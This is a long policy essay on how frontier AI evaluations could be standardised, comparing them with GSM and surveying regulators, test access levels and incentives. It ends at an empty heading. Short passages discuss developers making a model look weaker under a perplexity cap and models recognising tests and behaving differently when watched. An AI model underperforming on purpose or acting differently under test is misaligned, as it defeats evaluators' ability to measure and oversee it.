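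Safeguards determine whether a user can reach a dangerous capability. Two models may be equally able to explain how to make a poison, but one may do so for anyone who rephrases the question while the other resists expert attackers for weeks. The result of a safeguard test depends on the attackers' skill and time, so a standard would have to specify both. Tests of tendencies check whether a model would do harm without being asked to. A highly capable model that almost never does so may be safer than a weaker one that often does.

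A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only other tools, such as a search engine. Suppose 30% of beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with the model's help and 25% complete it with a search engine. The model adds 5 percentage points, even if it answers 90% of written biology questions correctly. A standard based only on the written questions would greatly overstate the danger here. It could understate the danger of another model that was better at correcting beginners' mistakes than at answering exam questions.

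These tests are harder to standardise because they depend on people, attackers and realistic surroundings, and because some of the material is too dangerous to publish. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive data on biological, chemical and cyber threats. Singapore's institute has discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, rather than the model alone. The Network plans to focus on agents next, but no common method exists yet for the areas that would matter most in a decision about severe risk.

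### Tests that wear out

Studying the published GSM tests in advance could only help a manufacturer build a phone that passed, which was the goal. Preparing an AI model for specific test questions can invalidate the result, because the questions are only a sample of what the tester wants to know about.

AI tests also become too easy within months. When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, the best verified model scored 0.51%. The record reached 7.8% on 9 July, 30.2% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September. By mid-November, six models from three developers had scored above 96%, so the test could hardly separate them. Some of the rise came from the new harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 79%, which left room to measure further improvement. Whether a test has become too easy therefore also depends on the protocol.

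Other tests have become outdated almost as quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench.

ARC Prize plans a new version of its test roughly every year, which was too slow for ARC-AGI-3. A formal standards body would be slower still. ETSI took 15 months to vote on GSM's first phase after the text was frozen, almost three times as long as ARC-AGI-3 lasted. An AI standard would therefore have to fix the method and let the questions change. To link old and new results, testers could run several models on both sets of questions and estimate how much harder the new set is.

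A shared standard would also have to deal with leaked test questions. A tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send it the questions, and the company could keep them. ARC Prize therefore calls the games it uses in such tests "semi-private" and requires developers to agree not to retain the data. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with a requirement to retain data, ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private games for signs that a model has been trained on the games.

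NIST has a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It will begin with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, keeping the questions secret means outsiders cannot check them for errors or bias.

Even new and secret questions may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use if it recognises them as a test.

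### How much outsiders may see

An evaluation standard would also need to specify what the developer must provide. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

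| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send questions and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates or low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

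More access can make a measurement more precise. If a model gives the right one-word answer with a probability of 70%, an evaluator with black-box access would have to ask the question about 84 times to estimate that probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points, since √(0.7 × 0.3/84) = 0.05. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability directly. White-box access also allows further training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

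Time matters as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest periods in their scheme exceed 20 working days. Developers have reasons to resist, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other common auditing methods. That seems plausible for AL2, but less certain for AL3, where some of the protective technology is still slow and cumbersome.

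Audits, which examine the company as well as the model, need a different scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and speak mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's word and covers the organisation as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
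- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted and examine more of the company. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. It is not yet feasible either.

An audit standard could adopt the first two levels now, but nobody can yet certify that a developer has hidden nothing important. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one no longer holds, for example after the model changes. A GSM type approval could cover thousands of identical phones for years, whereas an AI audit might be partly out of date within days.

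### The proposal to use one number

A single measure would avoid many of these choices. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

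Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the passage has N pieces and the model gave the actual ones the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely continuations. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

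The measure is attractive for a standard because it needs no harness, human baseline or marking scheme, and it can detect small improvements even after models have answered every question on a benchmark correctly. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use, keep it out of training data and allow for differences in how models divide words into pieces.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting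 ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore make its model more powerful while keeping its perplexity steady.

Kaplan's objection is strong, although Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in how any limit works. Developers normally want their models to look capable, but a limit would also give them a reason to make models near it look weak. Outsiders would then have to check that nobody had worsened a model's predictions on purpose. Black-box access would not be enough for that, because an evaluator needs the model's probabilities to calculate its perplexity.

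## Who writes and enforces AI evaluation rules

As of December 2026, only a few public authorities can require a developer to give outside evaluators access to a model. Most organisations that write or run AI evaluations depend on developers to cooperate, and some also depend on them for funding.

A body may have the power to write the criteria for an evaluation, run the test, accept someone else's result as proof, or compel a developer to take part. The European Commission comes closest to having all four powers. In the United States, different bodies hold these powers, and the federal government keeps part of its evaluation method secret.

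### Who can compel a developer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires most developers to document how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

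The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of pieces of training text, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The threshold is easy to check, but it does not measure what a model can do.

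These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

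California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure more than testing. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law does not prescribe a test, so a company could comply by following a weak framework.

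New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors first wanted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor negotiated a version much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger.

Congress could override both laws. Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm, reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws. The Department of Justice had also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A developer planning for 2027 can't be sure which state rules will remain in force, although neither move specifically targeted frontier testing.

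China has gone furthest in setting pass marks for AI tests. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set out how to do the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

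A sample of 1,000 is large enough to make the 90% pass mark meaningful. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would pass by luck only about once in 40 attempts, because the standard error is about one percentage point (√(0.88 × 0.12/1,000)). But the company may write the questions and mark the answers itself, which makes the pass mark much less strict than it looks. TC260 later turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which is formally a recommendation, though a company that ignored it would have trouble registering.

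These Chinese rules mainly cover the content that models produce for the public. They don't require testing whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone build a weapon. A governance framework that TC260 released in September 2025 does address misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but only as guidance.

### Who tests models in the United States

CAISI, the American centre that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, so the centre has not narrowed its work to machines that surpass humans.

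CAISSI tests models by agreement with their developers. It is responsible for unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June the White House was still pressing Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

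The centre is small for this job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for roughly 200 runs at the price of the most expensive GPT-6 Astra run ARC Prize published, with nothing left for staff. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

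CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why its safety reports on certain AI systems no longer appeared. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or deference to the industry could change the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't tell whether findings have been changed if the centre doesn't publish its reports.

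A classified process now runs alongside CAISSI's work. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order the president signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, decides which models cross the threshold.

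A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or advance clearance for new models.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, describes the June order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

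The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it used or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others had been able to review it with officials. Smaller AI companies were unhappy with the arrangement, according to the headline of Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

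The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply to the cyber tasks but hardly justify hiding the procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune, which quoted him in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), could not establish whether the White House withheld the framework for national security reasons or to avoid outside comment.

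In an article for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides who has crossed it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. Because the centres' contracts restrict outside work, they depend on money from the defence agencies rather than the developers, which makes them a better check on the developers than on the NSA.

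This arrangement may not be entirely voluntary. Fortune reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. Competitors that saw this happen may find it hard to decline an invitation to be tested. But while export controls can stop a release, they don't specify which test a developer should run or what score is good enough.

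In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page document, under which each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives all their reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work, so the company has considerable say over what the auditor measures.

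The president has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary. American testing is therefore moving from a standards institute that used to publish its results to security officials who mostly don't publish theirs.

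### Who writes the criteria

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but such standards hardly exist for frontier models.

European product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard that turns a legal duty into technical requirements. Their joint committee drafts it, the national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the result. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume these companies meet the legal duties it covers unless they can show otherwise.

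Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but attractive in practice because a company that ignores it has to prove by other means that it complies with the law. The presumption of compliance applies only to what the standard covers. If a harmonised standard covered tests of hacking ability but not of biological risk, a developer that followed it would still have to justify its biological tests from scratch.

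This process is running late for AI. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready. Even on time, the standards would not have helped much with frontier AI, because the request covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

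The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a substitute. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, academics and campaigners. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to evaluate each model for four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must send the Commission a report on the model. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

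Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Until a harmonised standard appears, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Meta has the same duties under the Act and must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

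The main formal committee for AI standards worldwide is Subcommittee 42, run jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. National standards bodies are its members and vote on its texts, while companies provide many of the experts and pay for their time. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and independent certifiers can audit organisations against it. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing risk, but not what its models can do.

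The International Network, a group of government bodies, began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* attributes the change of name to a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the group in 2026. Because the members are government bodies, taxpayers rather than developers fund it.

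Dropping "safety" from the Network's name helps governments agree on how to run a test without agreeing on how much danger is too much. The current American government would probably not have joined a discussion about acceptable danger. The change also means that nobody in the Network is trying to set a limit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. The guidance that members have published so far is not binding.

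Developers have their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund and control it. The Forum publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities. These reports are useful because the members have run more such tests than almost anyone else, but the Forum cannot make members follow them.

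OpenAI published its own playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, an evaluation report should disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools and harness it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. These are good recommendations, and evaluators who followed them would supply many of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from published scores, but no evaluator is obliged to do so.

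The newest body, the Appia Foundation, aims to connect such documents. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched it on 17 June with 13 members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Ericsson, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia is meant to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, with separate modules for models, infrastructure and applications. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic program that uses one company's model and runs on another's servers. Under Appia's plan, each supplier could have its own part checked once, and the program's maker could reuse that evidence instead of auditing each supplier again.

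So far this is a plan. According to a copy of the Linux Foundation's page on the project, any member can join the working groups that write the specifications, and a steering committee will decide whether Appia should also run certification schemes. Criteria alone would not determine who may assess models or what happens to a model that fails.

### Tested companies as authors of the tests

OpenAI, for example, develops some of the most capable models and also helps shape how models are evaluated. It wrote a playbook for evaluators, helped found both Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, and sends experts to the ISO/IEC subcommittee. Under the September accord, it will also meet the other five signatories regularly to establish AI safety standards. Critics of this arrangement fear that the companies will choose tests their models pass.

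They need not be dishonest for this to happen. An engineer who has spent years on one kind of test will naturally propose it, and a committee can more easily adopt a test that already exists. All developers also share an interest in evaluations that are quick, cheap and unlikely to delay a release. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which the American road safety agency crash-tests itself. The agency publishes the data and then sets national standards.

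Techstrong's report *Linux Foundation Launches Appia* argues that a large vendor acting alone would probably have produced a self-interested framework. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* presents the foundation as neutral ground where no single company controls the outcome. A neutral host is a fair answer to the fear that OpenAI will write rules against Google, but it doesn't address the interests the two companies share.

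Appia's membership helps more with that. Only three of its 13 founders (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft) develop large general-purpose models. Firms like Siemens and Mastercard mostly buy AI or build it into their products, and they would suffer if their suppliers' evidence proved worthless. Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko work on assessment and compliance, so they have a commercial interest in more checks. But people who neither make, buy nor check AI are not represented among the founders, though a model that passed evaluation could still harm them.

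Another reply is that outsiders can't write good tests alone, as the dispute over OpenAI's settings for ARC-AGI-3 suggests. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the federal centre more money and support, which a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would not do. OpenAI says tests by the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems.

These replies justify giving developers a large part in writing the method, but not letting them choose the evaluator, pay it or decide whether the result is good enough. Independence is easiest to secure on those three points. The British institute has public money and technical staff, so independent evaluation is clearly possible. Its American counterpart has an eighth of that budget and has published no reports, so it is currently a weak check on developers.

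### Where the rules overlap and conflict

A company that releases a frontier model in both America and Europe may have to describe its evaluations to the Commission and to the public in California, while the NSA, CAISSI and UK AISI test the model by agreement and an auditor examines the company under the accord. Much of the test data could serve several of these purposes, but each body may want different settings, a different level of access or a different form of report.

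The rules also cover different models. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it falls under Article 55 in Europe but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The NSA's threshold depends on cyber ability, so a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking could meet it while falling below the other two.

Secrecy causes a sharper conflict. The Network's members, including the United States, agree that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but the June order sets up a classified benchmark that the other members can't repeat. A developer that did well on it could hardly use the result to satisfy the Commission, since it might not be allowed to show how the test worked. CAISI's official tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring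 American dominance of international standards. The EU, also a Network member, wrote the strictest regulation, so CAISI and the EU will find it easier to share methods than to accept each other's conclusions.

Formal recognition of another authority's findings is rare. SB 53 lets California accept a safety incident report made under federal rules if the state finds those rules at least as strict as its own, but this does not extend to evaluations. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that they trust each other's work, though neither has promised to treat the other's findings as its own. OpenAI wants national institutions to "recognize trusted evidence" from one another, and Appia is meant to make that easier. For now, passing an evaluation in one country gives a developer useful evidence, but other countries do not have to accept it.

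The table lists first the bodies that can compel developers, then those that test by agreement and those that only write criteria.

| Body | Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | Binding | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with evaluation duties for those with systemic risk |
| European Commission | Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Developers of general-purpose models |
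| California | SB 53 | Binding | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports of frontier developers |
| New York | RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's law |
| Chinese regulators, with TC260 | 2023 measures and GB/T 45654 | Binding assessment; standard formally recommended | Generative AI services for the public, mainly their content |
| NSA and other US agencies | Order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Cyber abilities of the most capable models |
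| CAISSI | Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Unclassified tests of national security risks |
| UK AISI | Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| Six companies and the White House | Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and external audits |
| CEN and CENELEC | Harmonised standards, still late | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes the reference | High-risk AI systems |
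| ISO/IEC Subcommittee 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards | Voluntary | How organisations manage AI |
| International Network | Joint guidance | Voluntary | Methods of evaluation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports | Voluntary | Practices of its member companies |
| Appia Foundation | Planned specifications | Voluntary | Criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications |
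| OpenAI | Playbook of May 2026 | Voluntary | Reports by third-party evaluators |

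## Which conditions behind GSM hold for AI evaluation

Engineers and policy writers have compared AI with telecommunications before. Nokia contrasts the world's incompatible electrical plugs with the ITU's early work on global standards. Galmar, in *Achieving Global AI Governance*, asks why AI should not follow 3GPP, whose specifications he used as a young engineer. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, cite the 1865 agreement among twenty nations on telegraph standards, made before incompatible systems could become established. Neither Galmar nor Faveri and colleagues discuss the 1987 memorandum, so applying it to AI is an inference from the telecoms record.

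Seven conditions seem to have helped GSM. The table shows how each stood for 3G and how far it holds for AI evaluation.

| Condition | GSM | 3G | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties able to commit jointly | Operators with separate territories signed together | Rival firms each defended a design | Partly: there are few developers, but they compete |
| A scarce public resource | Governments reserved part of the 900 MHz band | The ITU named a band but could not reserve it | Market access in the EU, little elsewhere |
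| A private gain from sameness | Roaming and cheaper equipment | Large within each family, small between them | For a common format, not for a strict test |
| Mature methods | Digital prototypes had worked in Paris | Every candidate met the requirements | For simple tests only |
| The same result in every laboratory | One type of simulator, which arrived late | Evaluation groups could change the weights | Not yet shown |
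| No owner able to block the standard | Patents raised costs but did not stop it | Two firms could block seven of ten designs | Partly: a developer can still refuse access |
| No entrenched rivals | France and Germany had almost empty bands | Two large installed bases | Mostly, for now |

### Who could make the promise

The companies that signed the 1987 memorandum were going to buy GSM equipment, and manufacturers built what they ordered. In AI, the companies closest to making a joint promise are the ones whose products would be tested.

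Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The three companies hope to launch the body without government oversight and, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, by early 2027.

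The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to Li Jia (李佳) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Li adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first. It had considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but that plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it.

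The leading developers can therefore probably commit jointly, and three companies should find it easier to agree than 14 operators did. But SAFA would leave out Meta and many developers of open models at first. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers. That comparison is generous to SAFA, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

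A promise by buyers to purchase only models with a common test report would come closer to the 1987 memorandum. If ministries, banks, hospitals and cloud companies made that promise, developers would know the demand was coming, as Ericsson and Nokia did. But such a group would be hard to assemble because AI has thousands of large customers and no date by which they all need a new system.

### Something to attach the rule to

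Radio signals interfere with one another, so governments had to decide who could use the 900 MHz band, and they could reserve part of it for GSM. AI models don't interfere with one another in this way, so a government that wants similar leverage has to create it by attaching conditions to market access, its own contracts or computing power.

The EU has chosen to use market access as leverage. This affects any company that wants European customers, but gives the EU less control over a model that a developer uses only in-house.

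Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public contracts, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. A government can often do this without a new law. The requirements work only if the government is willing to go without the best model when its developer refuses an audit.

Computing power resembles spectrum most closely, because it is scarce and a few firms control the supply. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC has a near monopoly in advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML has one in a type of machine needed to make them. A rule tied to chips could cover models that never go on sale. But chips are private property, and governments would have to track them across borders. The rule could also become outdated, as the GSM Directive did, if developers learned to train dangerous models with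 less computing power. For now, market access looks most useful in Europe and public contracts elsewhere.

### What a developer gains by joining

An operator that left GSM would have lost roaming and cheap equipment, so the agreement needed little outside enforcement. A common format for AI tests and reports offers a similar but smaller gain. Suppose four developers each release three models a year, and five authorities want a test of every model. That takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 tests a year if each authority requires its own, but only 12 if they accept one another's results.

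By contrast, a strict test can delay a release or force a developer to remove a profitable feature, while a rival that uses a lenient test sells to the customers who don't want to wait.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 when both use lenient tests and their own formats. Adopting a common format costs a developer 1 and brings in 3, but only if its rival adopts it too. Using a strict test costs 3, but it also reduces the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and that reduction is worth 2 to each developer. If only one developer uses a strict test, it loses business worth 2 to the other. The table shows what a developer earns in each case.

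| Its choice | Rival uses the common format or strict test | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | 12 | 9 |
| Own format | 10 | 10 |
| Strict test | 11 | 7 |
| Lenient test | 14 | 10 |

With the format, each developer does best by matching its rival, so once both have adopted it, neither gains by dropping it. With the test, a developer gains 3 by being lenient whatever its rival does, although both would be better off strict (11 each) than lenient (10 each). Signing an agreement to be strict won't be enough to make developers keep it. The penalty for breaking it would have to be more than 3, or more than 6 if inspectors caught only half of the offenders. GSM had the same problem with its launch date, because operators gained by letting others start first.

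The figures are invented, but developers describe their position in much the same way. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Both statements concern the pace of development, not tests, and companies that want a joint slowdown have an interest in saying they can't act alone.

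Buyers could make strict testing the better choice for developers. If strict testing won a developer contracts worth 4, the developer would earn 15 against a strict rival and 11 against a lenient one, more than it would earn from lenient testing in either case. Car makers take part voluntarily in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, because good ratings sell cars. But people who buy a safe car mainly protect themselves and their passengers. Most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would never have been customers of the model's developer, so customers will pay too little to prevent such harm. A common format may spread by itself, but public authorities will have to enforce strict testing.

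### Whether the methods are ready

By 1987 the Paris tests had shown that digital radio worked. AI evaluation has had no equivalent success. Roberts and Ziosi see significant ambiguity about what to standardise, when and by whom (*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, 2025).

Whether AI evaluation is ready for shared standards depends on the kind of test. Governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have agreed on how to run tests scored by software, which suggests that the methods for running them are mature enough to standardise. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, and the Network leaves open how far a tester with little money may cut a test down before it stops being good practice.

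Tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies are less mature. One serious obstacle is that a model may recognise a test without any sign of this in its output. The Network warns that measuring such recognition is still a research problem. If a standard fixed these tests now, laboratories might get closely matching results that are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Laboratories would also need to get the same result from the same model. They already share some tools, such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which both run many public benchmarks and log the results. But shared software doesn't guarantee matching results. The Network notes that a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the host company groups requests.

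Laboratories usually find such problems by measuring the same sample and comparing their results. Suppose ten laboratories test one model and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If chance alone would produce 3 points, differences in procedure account for √(5² − 3²) = 4 points, which is most of the disagreement. An open-weight model makes a good sample because anyone can download and run it and its files don't change. Until institutes run such comparisons regularly, nobody can tell whether a result from London would hold in Singapore.

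### Access, secret tests and old habits

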